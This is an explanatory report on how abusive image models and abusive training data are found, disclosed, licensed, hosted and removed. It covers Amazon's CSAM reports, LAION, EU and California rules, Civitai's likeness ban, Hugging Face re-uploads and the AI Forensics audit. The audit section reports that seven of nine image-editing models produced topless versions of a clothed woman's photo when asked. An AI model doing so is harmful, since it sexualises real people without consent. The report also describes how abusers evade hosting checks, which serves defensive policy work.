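Amazon checks its data before training, which is the right order. In 2025 it scanned billions of items from the public web, removed 1,098,047 that might be CSAM and reported them all to NCMEC. But the reports were nearly useless. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* relays NCMEC's complaint that they left out the files, their hashes and any context about where Amazon had found them. Amazon told Engadget in January 2026 that it lacked the data for actionable reports because the material came from third parties (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*).

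Amazon's reports also misled the public. NCMEC's form has a single box marked "Generative AI", which companies tick both for AI-generated images and for images they find in training data. In the first half of 2025, 380,000 of the 485,000 reports with that box ticked came from Amazon. None of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated images, but newspapers and politicians took the reports as evidence of a surge in AI-generated CSAM.

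Nearly all of them turned out not to concern CSAM either. In an April letter to Senator Charles Grassley, Amazon (2026) said human reviewers had found 99.6% to be false positives and confirmed 4,376. It retracted the rest and gave NCMEC the web addresses of confirmed images where it had them. So it did have usable source details for at least some of the material. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* put the number of AI-related reports for 2025 at 1.5 million, but a later NCMEC page, *Generative AI (GAI)*, put it at just over 400,000.

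Amazon had deliberately set its scanner to flag too much. This is sensible for filtering, since a false alarm removes only one picture out of billions, but a false alarm that gets reported can take up an analyst's time. A developer can use a low threshold to decide what to leave out of training and still have people check the matches before it sends them to a hotline. Amazon could have avoided much of the confusion by publishing the threshold and its purpose at the start.

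### What a useful disclosure contains

These cases suggest what a releaser should publish with its model and update when something goes wrong:

- **Sources:** the name and version of each dataset, and the main websites it scraped.
- **Dates:** when it collected the links and when it downloaded the pictures, since links die and their contents change.
- **Filters and thresholds:** which classifier it used, the score at which it removed an image, and how many images that removed. LAION did this for both versions of its cleaned dataset.
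- **Hash lists:** whose lists it checked, on what date, and whether the matching was exact or perceptual.
- **Known failures:** how many illegal items anyone has found since, and what the filters are likely to miss.
- **Affected versions:** every model the releaser trained on the data, including fine-tunes of its own.
- **A contact for removal:** an address that someone reads, for victims and researchers.

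The releaser should keep the full list of links and hashes private but ready to share with a hotline. If a child-protection group later identifies a victim's image, the releaser can say within hours which of its models were trained on it.

### What the EU and California require

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) specifies what the summary must contain. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The provider of a 2024 model such as Flux would therefore still have time, if the model is large enough to count as general-purpose.

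California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to describe their training data, mostly at a high level. It covers generative AI systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022, including free ones. It has no size threshold, so it applies to smaller image models that the EU rule leaves out.

| Item | EU summary | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Large public datasets, and the top 10% of scraped domains (less for small firms) | Sources or owners of the datasets |
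| Dates | Collection period for scraped data | Collection period and first use |
| Filters and thresholds | General account of how the provider removed illegal content | Whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why |
| Hash lists | Not specifically | No |
| Known failures | Not specifically | No |
| Affected versions | Models that the summary covers | The system in question |
| Contact for removal | Provider's contact details, but no removal procedure | No |

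Under either law, the owner of a derivative model would learn whether its base model used LAION-5B. But a developer could comply with either law without saying whether it had checked its training data against any hash list. The EU summary was designed largely for copyright holders, and AB 2013 requires disclosures about copyright and personal information but not about illegal images.

Most people who make adapters use far too little compute to count as providers under EU law, so they don't have to publish a summary of their training data. The EU rule therefore doesn't require disclosure of the data used to train most likeness models.

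Early compliance was poor. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five documents to assess, and none were from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The best was for Apertus, a Swiss family of open text models. The worst was Microsoft's document for Phi-4, which Microsoft had not labelled as a summary. When asked whether it had used public data for training, Microsoft answered that it follows the laws on personal information.

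Only one of the five summaries covered an image model, Bria 3.2, and none covered a video model. Bria's summary scored 87% for transparency and 95% for usefulness. These high scores don't mean outsiders learned much, because Bria says it trained only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about licensed data. The scores measure how well a company filled in the document, not whether the data were legal.

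Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Five days after that date, the AI Accountability Lab's tracker, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), showed a clear improvement. The lab has since found 80 summaries and thinks 46 models lack one, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*. Both times, about a third of the models that the lab thinks should have a summary lacked one. These totals combine text, image and video models, so they don't give a compliance rate for developers of the open image and video models that abusers favour.

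The AI Office is investigating, but it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Office may question developers that publish vague summaries long before fining them.

### Abusers, lawsuits and open developers

Disclosure could lead abusers to illegal material. Thiel first hoped to simply delete the bad links, then realised that a public change log would be a list of addresses for CSAM. LAION dealt with this by removing far more entries than it needed to. The less strict of its two cleaned versions leaves out about 65 million entries, so someone who compares it with the original gets roughly 29,000 other links for every suspect one. This makes the illegal material harder to find, but some risk remains. Most releasers can avoid the problem more easily, because the counts, dates and list names described above don't show where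 any image is, and only hotlines need the links.

Developers also fear copyright suits, with good reason. Getty Images accused Stability AI of copying more than 12 million pictures, and one stated aim of the EU summary is to help rightsholders enforce their rights. A company that expects a lawsuit will disclose as little as it can. Thiel observed that newer versions of Stable Diffusion were better in some ways but came with less information about their training. However, a developer can make the disclosures that matter most for preventing abuse without identifying anyone's copyrighted work. It can name the hash lists it checked its data against, admit its filter's failures and publish a contact address. Naming the data sources does carry legal risk, and few companies are likely to do it in detail unless the law makes all their competitors do the same.

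The complaint that disclosure penalises open developers is the fairest of the three. Thiel could audit LAION-5B only because LAION had published it, and he worried that readers would blame open source for what he found. He suspected that closed models had the same problem to varying degrees. Amazon's 4,376 confirmed images support that suspicion, as do the more than 12,000 reports of CSAM in training data that NCMEC now counts for 2025. If regulators and journalists punish only the developers whose data they can inspect, others will hide theirs. Regulators and journalists should ask closed developers for the same information, and judge all developers by what they checked beforehand and how they responded when they learned of illegal material.

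By that standard, LAION did well after December 2023 and poorly before. Its clean-up report gives more detail about matches and thresholds than the EU requires. But LAION's lead engineer had acknowledged in 2021 that illegal links might have slipped through. Thiel thinks LAION could have filtered out all the known CSAM if it had consulted a child-safety organisation while building the dataset.

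## How can a fine-tune made for abuse be recognised and refused?

Even if a model's training data is clean, someone can later fine-tune the model on a classmate's face. Hawkins and colleagues found that training a model to reproduce a person's likeness can take as little as 15 minutes, and a releaser can't prevent people from doing this at home. But people who want to share the resulting fine-tune, or who lack the hardware to make or run it, depend on services that can refuse them. To refuse them, those services need to recognise what a fine-tune is for.

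### Where someone can refuse

| Point of refusal | Who decides | What they can examine | How an abuser gets round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Releaser | Public pages and reports | Ignores it |
| Training service | Company that trains adapters for customers | The training pictures | Trains at home |
| Upload | Hosting platform | The file, its description and sample images | Mislabels the file or picks another site |
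| Search listing | Platform or search engine | The same, plus later reports | Shares a direct link |
| Loading software | Maker of the program, or whoever runs it online | The file, and online also the prompts and images | Uses a different program |

A platform can remove a file from search results while someone reviews it, since the removal is easy to undo. A program on a home computer could compare each adapter with a list of known-bad fine-tunes without sending any information to the program's maker. Skilled users could delete that check, but most people probably wouldn't.

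Companies that run models for others have more control. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes how OctoML, which supplied Civitai's computing power, added a filter against sexually explicit images and then ended the relationship. Civitai could look for another supplier, but a company that runs a model can stop abuse on its own service at once, even if the adapter stays online.

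### What the licences forbid

The licence is the only point in the table that the releaser fully controls. Many image models carry a Responsible AI License, or RAIL, which lists forbidden uses. The OpenRAIL versions otherwise let people use, change and share the model freely. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow et al., 2024) found RAIL licences on 24% of the licensed model pages on Hugging Face in January 2024. They were most common on text-to-image models, largely because Stable Diffusion had been released under one.

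The *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License* (2022) forbids 11 kinds of use, from exploiting minors to giving medical advice. None of them mentions sexual images of adults, and lawful pornography is allowed. A releaser would have to treat a fake nude as harassment, a breach of local law or harmful personal information.

Newer licences are more direct. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* bans CSAM and non-consensual intimate images by name. It also forbids violating a person's publicity or "digital replica" rights, so some likeness models may breach it even if nobody makes a nude with them. Users must either run content filters or have the output reviewed before sharing it. Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) bans all sexually explicit content, including content people generate on their own machines with downloaded weights.

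Under the CreativeML licence, anyone who shares a derivative must include these restrictions in their own terms as an "enforceable provision". *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023) points out that this doesn't require anyone to enforce the restrictions and leaves it unclear who could. The Flux licence deals with this by granting every recipient their rights directly from Black Forest Labs, even if they got the model from someone else.

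The licences differ more on termination. The CreativeML licence has no general termination clause, and its copyright grant is "irrevocable", though subject to the licence's conditions. It reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely, but this has little effect on a copy stored on someone else's computer. The Flux licence ends automatically when someone breaches it, and that person must then stop using and sharing the model and any derivatives. An older Stability AI licence also required users to delete the model. Termination makes no practical difference until someone notices the breach.

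A victim can't enforce the Flux licence herself, because it gives no rights to third parties. She has to persuade Black Forest Labs to act.

### Where the restrictions disappear

Some models have no such restrictions to pass on. Black Forest Labs released its larger FLUX.2 models under the non-commercial licence, but the smallest under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that Apache's broad grant of rights leaves no legal room to limit use. If someone makes an abusive adapter for one of the small models, the company probably can't object under the licence, although the adapter may still be illegal. The company expects small models to be the most widely used on home computers.

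Restrictions also disappear as people build on a model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 2 million models on Hugging Face, found that derivatives often carry more permissive licences than the models they came from. One of its examples is Google's Gemma, whose terms ban sexually explicit content and require people to pass those terms on.

*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced models on Hugging Face into applications on GitHub. Licences written for AI models, such as OpenRAIL, were kept in only 4.2% of those steps. Of 321 applications that used the code-writing model StarCoder and declared a licence, 314 had dropped the model's licence category. The study covers popular models that declare their training data, which few models do, and it compares licence labels without checking what the law would require. Dropping the label doesn't cancel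 the licence's restrictions, but the next user may never learn of them.

### Has any releaser enforced one?

There appears to be no public case of a releaser suing anyone, or formally terminating a licence, over an abusive derivative. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) found that no model creator had sought damages or a court order for any breach of its terms. Creators had only suspended some accounts on their own platforms, which doesn't affect anyone running downloaded weights.

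Henderson and Lemley, who write about American law, think model creators have good reason to avoid court. An ordinary open-source licence works because the author owns the copyright and can withdraw permission. Model weights are probably not copyrightable, so a releaser may have no permission to withdraw. It could sue for breach of contract instead, but a contract binds only people who agreed to it, and someone who gets an adapter from a friend may not have agreed to one.

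Companies that train on scraped web pages also have a reason not to sue, because winning could help the websites they scraped enforce their own terms. But restrictions on harmful use have a better chance in court than bans on building competing models. Henderson and Lemley note that a ban on impersonating real people protects privacy, which copyright law doesn't cover. They would still prefer legislators to ban harmful uses directly.

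Black Forest Labs comes closest to active enforcement. The company writes in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) that it looks for misuse among outside developers and sends takedown requests to websites, services and businesses that misuse its models. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, the model's information page, adds that the company may contact known users of the model at random to check that they have filters or manual review. Neither document gives the number of takedown requests or their results, so outsiders can't tell how often the requests work.

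A licence can influence a hosting platform even without a lawsuit. BigScience, the research project behind an early OpenRAIL licence, describes the restrictions as a deterrent even when nobody enforces them. There is better evidence that they deter companies than that they deter anonymous uploaders. When Stability AI banned explicit content in July 2025, Civitai barred the affected Stability models and 563 derivatives from its online generator and removed fewer than 6,000 explicit images, according to its *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025).

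People could still download those 563 derivatives, which few had used. The change did not affect Stable Diffusion 1.5 or SDXL, another popular Stability model, so explicit derivatives of both stayed available. Stability's new terms led a large company to change its practice within days, but they did not cover the older models that abusers were most likely to have.

### Names, tags and exact copies

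Once a releaser or host has decided what to refuse, it has to find the files. The simplest method is to search names, descriptions and tags. Hawkins and colleagues found the likeness models they studied this way, so it catches many uploaders who advertise what they have made. An uploader can evade it by leaving out the person's name or giving the file a harmless description. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) notes that platforms still rely heavily on what uploaders disclose, including sample images and trigger words, which are words in a prompt that activate what an adapter has learned.

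Once a reviewer has identified a fine-tune as made for abuse, the host can compute the file's hash and block any upload with the same hash, without relying on the uploader's honesty. False matches are so unlikely that the host can do this automatically. But a re-saved copy would get past the block because its hash would be different, just as the half-size version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 would get past a block on the full-size file.

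### Comparing the weights

Comparing the weights themselves can catch altered copies. The program modelDNA makes a fingerprint from parts of a model, reading roughly 100 to 300 megabytes of a language model with 7 billion weights. This is useful on Hugging Face, where more than 60% of models have no documented parent (*modelDNA*, 2026).

The method can also take a merged model apart. Suppose a host suspects that someone mixed a known-bad model with a harmless one. If w₁ and w₂ are samples of the two models' weights and m is the same sample from the merge, the program looks for the share α that makes

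m ≈ αw₁ + (1 − α)w₂

as accurate as possible across all the samples. If one weight is 0.2 in the bad model, 0.6 in the harmless one and 0.5 in the merge, that weight suggests α = 0.25, and thousands of others should agree. The host needs fingerprints of both suspected parents to do this.

*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) describes a similar method that could tell fine-tuned, compressed and merged descendants from models trained independently. The tests mostly used language models, so a site that hosts image models would need to try it on those first. The method also can't detect what a model was made for, since an adapter for watercolours and one for undressing people can share a base model. The paper warns that a high score doesn't prove wrongdoing.

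To detect purpose, researchers have begun to study the adapters' own numbers. An adapter changes a weight matrix by adding BA, and the same change can come from many different pairs of B and A, so it makes more sense to compare the product than the files. Mathematicians can split the product into separate directions of change, ordered by strength:

BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here u₁ is the direction in which the adapter pushes that layer's output most strongly, and σ₁ measures how strongly. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) builds a signature from these leading directions and finds that it reveals which subjects an adapter learned, without running the model. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) runs the model on random noise and records its internal activity instead of producing a picture. Both methods avoid the legal problem of making CSAM to test for it.

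These checks are less useful for images of adults, because evidence that an adapter makes sexual images doesn't show whether they depict a real person who objects. An adapter can also change things its maker never intended, and *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* warns that finding these changes doesn't show which one the training was meant to produce. Someone could also hide an abusive ability among many harmless ones, or train a new adapter unlike any that reviewers have seen.

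### Checking the training pictures

A training service can check the training pictures before it trains an adapter. It could compare them with a list of hashes, such as the one the IWF shares with its member companies, including Black Forest Labs (IWF, 2025). As with hash checks on training datasets, this catches only known CSAM.

When the target is an adult, the training pictures are often innocent. A man who wants fake nudes of a colleague may upload 20 photographs of her at parties and on holiday, because the base model or another adapter will supply the nudity. Face-matching software can show that all 20 are of the same woman, which is enough for the service to ask for her consent, but it can't show what the man plans to do with the adapter. Few hosts could run this check, because an uploaded adapter doesn't normally come with its training pictures.

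### Testing what a model produces

The most direct test is to prompt a model and examine its outputs. When Black Forest Labs commissioned tests of its FLUX.2 models, human reviewers counted an image as potential non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) based partly on whether the person was undressed and still identifiable. The company acknowledges that this evaluation could not measure what happens after someone fine-tunes the models or adds an adapter, although much of the abuse happens this way.

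AI Forensics, the non-profit that audited Hugging Face's Spaces, built an automatic version. It announced the prototype on 5 August 2026 in an update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026). Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, explain that looking for explicit output isn't enough, because people also make explicit images with consent. The picture must also still show the person in the original photograph. Their approach has three steps:

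1. Send a photograph of a clothed person to an image-editing Space and ask for a sexualised version.
2. Compare the faces in the two pictures. Software such as ArcFace turns each face into a list of numbers, and similar faces have similar numbers.
3. Check the output for sexual content, using either a body-part detector or a more general image classifier.

A Space can make NCII of whoever is in a photograph if it returns a sexual picture with the same face. This result doesn't prove that anyone has used the Space that way, or that every user lacks the pictured person's consent. A tester can avoid sexualising a real person by using an AI-generated portrait, as AI Forensics did in its earlier audit.

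There is good evidence that a host like Hugging Face could test Spaces automatically, although some people had argued that it couldn't because each Space runs its own code. Bouchaud and Faddoul found that 83% of the 55 top trending image-editing Spaces use Gradio, a toolkit that lets other programs send requests to almost any app built with it. AI Forensics' system found several Spaces that could undress people in images, even though it was run from outside the company.

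Bouchaud and Faddoul acknowledge the system's limits. The cut-off for deciding that two faces match is arbitrary. A nudity detector misses some sexualised pictures, such as those of a clothed woman in a sexual pose. The system also can't recognise fake nudes of celebrities that users make without uploading a photograph, and it can't query every Space. Bouchaud and Faddoul don't give an error rate, so nobody can yet say how many harmless Spaces the system would flag across the whole site.

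The celebrity gap matters even more for likeness models, which contain the person's appearance and need no photograph. A host could compare a model's output with reference pictures of the person, but only if it knew whom to look for. An output test can also miss an adapter if the tester doesn't know its trigger word. A victim's report is very useful here because it gives the host both the name and the face.

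### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

Hugging Face had about 2.9 million models in July 2026. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10,000 of them are abusive, and that a detector catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of harmless models. If N is the number of models scanned and A the number of abusive ones, the share of flags that are correct, called precision, is

precision = 0.95A / (0.95A + 0.01(N − A))

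The detector flags 9,500 abusive models and 28,900 harmless ones, so only about 25% of its flags are correct. That share is much higher if the host first narrows the search to 100,000 image derivatives that include all the abusive models.

| Illustrative scan | Abusive models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2.9 million models | 9,500 | 28,900 | 25% |
| 100,000 selected image derivatives | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |
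| The same 100,000, with 5% false positives | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |

The last row may be more realistic. A detector rarely mistakes a translation model for a nudifier, so most of its false alarms are probably image models, especially lawful pornographic ones. If the host searches only image models, the false-positive rate will probably be above 1%.

A narrower search can also miss abusive models. If uploaders omit the information that identifies a fifth of them as image derivatives, the detector will not check those 2,000 files. Hosts should therefore test what kind of model a file contains instead of trusting its label.

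At five minutes a file, checking every flag from the full scan would take 3,200 hours, compared with about 870 for the narrower scan in the second row. If the host deleted everything flagged by even the narrower scan, it would wrongly accuse 900 uploaders. *modelDNA* treats a false accusation as the worst mistake a model-tracing tool can make. That standard is too strong for suspected abuse, because leaving up a model of a private woman can do more harm than hiding a landscape model for two days.

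The sensible compromise is to hide flagged files quickly and have a person decide whether to delete them. The uploader should learn which rule the file broke and be able to appeal to a different reviewer, for instance by providing proof of consent. Exact copies of a known-bad fine-tune don't need a new review if someone checked the original decision properly. Suspected CSAM models should go to an organisation with legal authority to test them.

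When the person depicted reports a model, the host should hide the file immediately and ask the uploader for evidence of consent, without making her prove what the model can do. She has picked out one file from millions, so that file is much more likely to be abusive than one chosen at random.

### Hard cases

A performer might sell an adapter of herself and want customers to make explicit images with it. The CreativeML licence could allow this, but Stability AI's newer policy would forbid it. The host should get consent directly from her, since an uploader can forge it. The consent should mention sexual images specifically, because agreeing to appear in a fashion adapter doesn't cover nudes. She should also know before she agrees that nobody can recall downloaded copies.

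Satire is harder because the same adapter can put a politician in a clown costume or a pornographic scene. Civitai avoids the problem by banning likeness models of all real people "regardless of context or rating" (*Policy Update*, 2025). This ban is easy to apply, but it also excludes harmless jokes and models of people who consent. Hugging Face bans sexual content made without explicit consent, but 404 Media found nothing in its content policy that explicitly forbids likeness models. Hugging Face's rule leaves room for satire, but whether someone breaks it depends on what they do with the file after downloading it, which the host can't see.

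Hosts should refuse likeness models of private people who haven't agreed to them, because the risk is serious and refusing them would block little satire. Bouchaud and Faddoul found that 96% of the NCII requests to a Space they ran involved people who weren't public figures. For politicians, a host could reasonably allow adapters whose name, samples and description are clearly non-sexual, and remove any that the uploader promotes for making nudes. Some people will still misuse the remaining adapters, and a host that can't accept that risk should adopt Civitai's rule.

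A general explicit model depicts nobody in particular, and adults can use it lawfully. But Thorn found that offenders preferred these models, so one isn't safe just because it doesn't carry a real person's name. A releaser or host should refuse a general explicit model that can also depict children, unless safeguards reliably stop it from producing sexual images of them. It should also refuse one whose maker bundles it with likeness models or advertises it for undressing photographs. If a model has neither problem, a company that bans it is choosing what it wants to host, and should say so instead of calling the model abusive.

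## What should hosting platforms do, and what happened when they acted?

A hosting platform can remove an abusive fine-tune from the place where most people would find it, but it can't stop someone from uploading it elsewhere. In 2025 Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models that reproduced real people's likenesses, and by July users had put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. The effect of the deletion depends on how much harder the models became to find and use, and on whether the next host was willing to look for them.

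### Civitai before the ban

At first Civitai allowed likeness models, banned sexual images of the people they depicted, and removed a model if the person asked. A victim had to discover the model herself, on a site she might never have heard of. Her request removed only that one file, and anyone could train another. 404 Media's *Inside the AI Porn Marketplace Where Everything and Everyone Is for Sale* described thousands of models on the site that could produce pornographic scenes and were trained on pictures that people had scraped from the internet without consent.

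In autumn 2023 Civitai introduced "bounties", which let users describe a model they want and offer a reward for it in the site's virtual currency ($1 per 1,000 units). 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* found that many early bounties were for likenesses of celebrities and influencers, almost all of them women. At least one was for the likeness of a private person with no significant online presence.

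*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 bounties posted on Civitai between October 2023 and January 2025 and confirmed that 323 were requests for deepfakes of real people. The true number may be higher, because a language model did the first screening and, for the most explicit requests, could read only the text. Only 24 of the 323 came with sample images that Civitai rated as adult, but this doesn't show how many buyers went on to make nudes, since anyone who receives a likeness adapter can do that at home. Some requests were openly for sexual deepfakes, which Civitai's rules already banned.

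Civitai added filters to its own image generator in December 2023, after 404 Media reported that people were using it to make images that "could be categorized as child pornography". One filter blocked prompts that combined a celebrity's name with sexual terms. Another automatically loaded a small add-on, meant to keep children out of the images, whenever a prompt had a mature theme. On the day Civitai introduced it, the add-on's page already showed more than 1.4 million images. When 404 Media tested the celebrity filter, it stopped fake nudes of some very famous women but not of others, and a filter that relies on a list of names can't protect private people because they are never on the list.

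These filters had no effect on people who ran the models at home. OctoML, Civitai's computing supplier, ended the relationship despite the filters, but within days Civitai told users it had found a possible replacement.

Payment companies had more influence. Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025 and a month later banned all models made to reproduce real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai attributed the ban to pressure from payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe. Journalists had been documenting the abuse for almost two years by then. Their reports had led to filters, but Civitai kept the likeness models until its income was at risk.

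### How the models reached Hugging Face

Civitai announced that uploaders would have "a short period of time" before it removed their models. Some users had been organising on the chat service Discord since earlier in May, when they first heard about the payment problems, and they used the time to download as much as they could. By July, 404 Media found hundreds of people in the Discord channel, still locating deleted models and uploading them to Hugging Face. They shared a program that did this in batches.

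The new copies had names such as "Test model", so someone searching Hugging Face for a celebrity wouldn't find them. The archivists ran a separate website that listed which file depicted whom. Hugging Face moderators who looked only at a file's page couldn't have known what it was.

But the copies were easy to identify by their file hashes. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, had collected data on Civitai's models for *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025). They gave 404 Media's reporter a spreadsheet of the deleted models that included each file's hash. Because the archivists had uploaded exact copies, the hashes still matched, and the reporter found more than 5,000 models. Hugging Face could have run the same check on its own files if it had asked Civitai or the researchers for the list.

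The 5,000 are about a tenth of the models Civitai deleted, but they are only the ones a reporter found a few weeks into the effort. The number of deleted models is also uncertain. Wagner and Cetinic had surveyed 221,304 files and flagged 33,804 of them (15%) as adapters depicting real people. The later figure of at least 50,000 probably reflects further uploads or a broader count.

Hugging Face didn't answer 404 Media's questions. A week later the news site Transformer sent it a list of web addresses, including one for a model made to produce sexual images of an actress with a teenage appearance. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the company then removed some of the models but not all. It didn't ban the few users who had uploaded most of them, and their accounts still contained many similar models. A spokesperson said the team was always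 working to identify content that broke the rules, and asked people to report any they knew of.

That reply would be reasonable for a file nobody had mentioned before. But a news outlet had already published the story and a list of hashes existed, so Hugging Face could have found thousands of files without waiting for individual reports.

### What the archive looked like a year later

*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) provides the best evidence of what happened afterwards. It searched eight hosting platforms for image models that uploaders openly advertised for something the platforms restrict, and found 23,947 by the end of May 2026. This definition is broad. About three-quarters of the models were sexual, 38% were for copying protected characters such as cartoon heroes, and some were for both. The count also treats each version and copy as a separate model.

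One of the eight platforms is an archive that indexes models from other sites and publishes no content policy. Wang and colleagues found 8,318 of the models there. Civitai had already removed 997 of these from its site, but people could still get them through the archive. Much of the archive's storage was on Hugging Face, in 942 repositories (folders that a user controls) belonging to 424 accounts. Four in five of these repositories had a missing or empty description. Hugging Face relies heavily on users to report bad models, and users can't report a model if they can't tell what it does.

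The same figures suggest that Hugging Face could deal with the problem. The archive's links led to 3,820 files, which one person could review in about 320 hours, or eight working weeks, at five minutes each. Reviewing the 424 accounts first would probably be faster, since a third of the repositories each held more than 100 model files.

Less is known about Civitai itself. Wang and colleagues found that the number of new restricted models there barely changed, from 451 in April 2025 to 446 in May. But this comparison mostly tests the April rules, because the likeness ban came late in May and few of the models depicted real people. Across all eight platforms, they classified only 935 models as likeness or deepfake models, compared with the 50,000 that Civitai deleted. The ban may have cleared most of these models from public view, but searches for general terms like "nudify" may also have missed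 models named after a person.

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports a May 2026 search of several platforms for coded terms often linked to sexual abuse. The results suggested that the platforms, particularly Civitai, still had many models for such abuse, although a coded term doesn't prove what a model is for. Nobody seems to have published a proper comparison of likeness models on Civitai before and after the ban, although Civitai has the records to do it.

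### The Australian terms

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, got Hugging Face to change its rules in 2025. eSafety had found that Australians were downloading models from platforms like Hugging Face and using them to make sexual images of children, including real children and survivors of earlier abuse. The regulator compares these platforms to app stores, because both control how a powerful product reaches the public.

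After eSafety raised its concerns, Hugging Face changed its terms of service for all account holders worldwide. Anyone who uploads a model must now take steps to minimise the risk that people use it to make child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Hugging Face must enforce this rule when it learns of a breach.

Hugging Face asks for "appropriate steps" in its terms, which could mean removing sexual images from the training data, adding a filter or restricting who can download the model. A company with a safety team will know how to do some of this but a hobbyist may not, so Hugging Face would help more people comply by publishing a short list of what it accepts for each kind of model.

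The new terms don't protect adults. eSafety's briefing *Unlawful Material Codes and Standards* (2026) confirms that the Australian rules behind them can't deal with systemic abuse of adults. Hugging Face's own policy covered both adults and children, but a regulator was checking compliance only for children. Even the new terms had produced few visible safeguards on popular Spaces by the following summer.

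### The audit of July 2026

AI Forensics examined Hugging Face's Spaces, which run on computers that Hugging Face supplies. Someone who could not install Flux and load an adapter only has to upload a photograph.

For its audit in June 2026, AI Forensics collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of task and had a language model read the source code of the nearly 500 that produced images or video. Only 3% checked their output for explicit content, and most of those used a free filter that came with Stable Diffusion. None checked the user's prompt or uploaded picture.

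The researchers also tested nine leading image-editing models, because a missing filter would matter less if the models refused such requests. They uploaded an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and asked, in plain words, for a topless version. Seven of the nine produced one. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse requests like this, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*.

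For the third part, AI Forensics set up image-editing Spaces where visitors could upload a picture and type a request but always got an error message. The Spaces had ordinary descriptions and didn't advertise sexual content. In a week they received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages.

| Requests to the decoy Spaces | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | | 1,081 |
| Sexual requests | 73% of all | 790 |
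| Requests to undress or sexualise the person pictured | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Requests concerning a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

Women made up 95% of the people users wanted to sexualise. Hardly any of those targeted were public figures, so a filter based on famous names, like the one Civitai tried in 2023, would have stopped very few of the requests.

The audit is good evidence that these tools were easy to abuse and that many people tried, but weaker evidence of how common such requests are across Hugging Face. A model sorted the requests, and AI Forensics checked a sample by hand but didn't publish an error rate. It is also unclear how many pictures showed real people and how many were AI-generated.

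AI Forensics calls the 73% a lower bound because its Spaces weren't advertised as sexual. That is plausible, but the error message could have inflated the figure. A user whose sexual request fails may reword it several times, and each new wording would count as another request. Someone who wanted to remove a background would probably go to another Space. The most-liked Spaces may also differ from the rest, although they are the ones most visitors see.

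The experiment raised an ethical question because it collected what people typed without telling them it was research. AI Forensics recorded no accounts or internet addresses, generated no images and showed its findings to Hugging Face before publishing them. The design seems justified, because asking for permission would have changed how people behaved and the researchers kept nothing that could identify a visitor.

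### How Hugging Face and the authorities responded

Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in how widely developers of image-editing tools had adopted safeguards, and said it was working on the problem. It also said filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform wasn't technically possible. Senator Margaret Hassan repeated both statements in a letter to the company on 30 July, published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). She asked what review a Space goes through before the public can use it, how many Spaces Hugging Face had removed, and how people can report a tool used to make fake nudes of them.

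Hugging Face could require a filter only on Spaces that edit photographs of people, and test the popular ones before listing them. The AI Forensics prototype has already shown that such tests can run automatically. The technical objection has some merit against a single filter for all 1.5 million Spaces, which have uses as different as translation and chess, but Hugging Face doesn't need a single filter.

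Such a filter would sometimes block a lawful nude, such as a photographer's retouched portrait. That is acceptable for a free public demo, since the photographer can run the same model on her own computer. Hugging Face shouldn't leave the filter to whoever uploads the model. Wang and colleagues studied 1,141 complete models, as distinct from adapters, and only 45 of them included the standard safety filter. Eight of those 45 came with instructions for turning it off.

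The European Commission said it was examining the findings and pointed to its rules for online platforms and AI (Brandstätter (2026), *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*). In France, the High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the case to the Commission, the police's online reporting service and the media regulator (Loupia (2026), *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). Stan argues that the EU's ban on nudifiers does not cover the tools on Hugging Face, a concern that is fair for downloadable weights but less so for Spaces.

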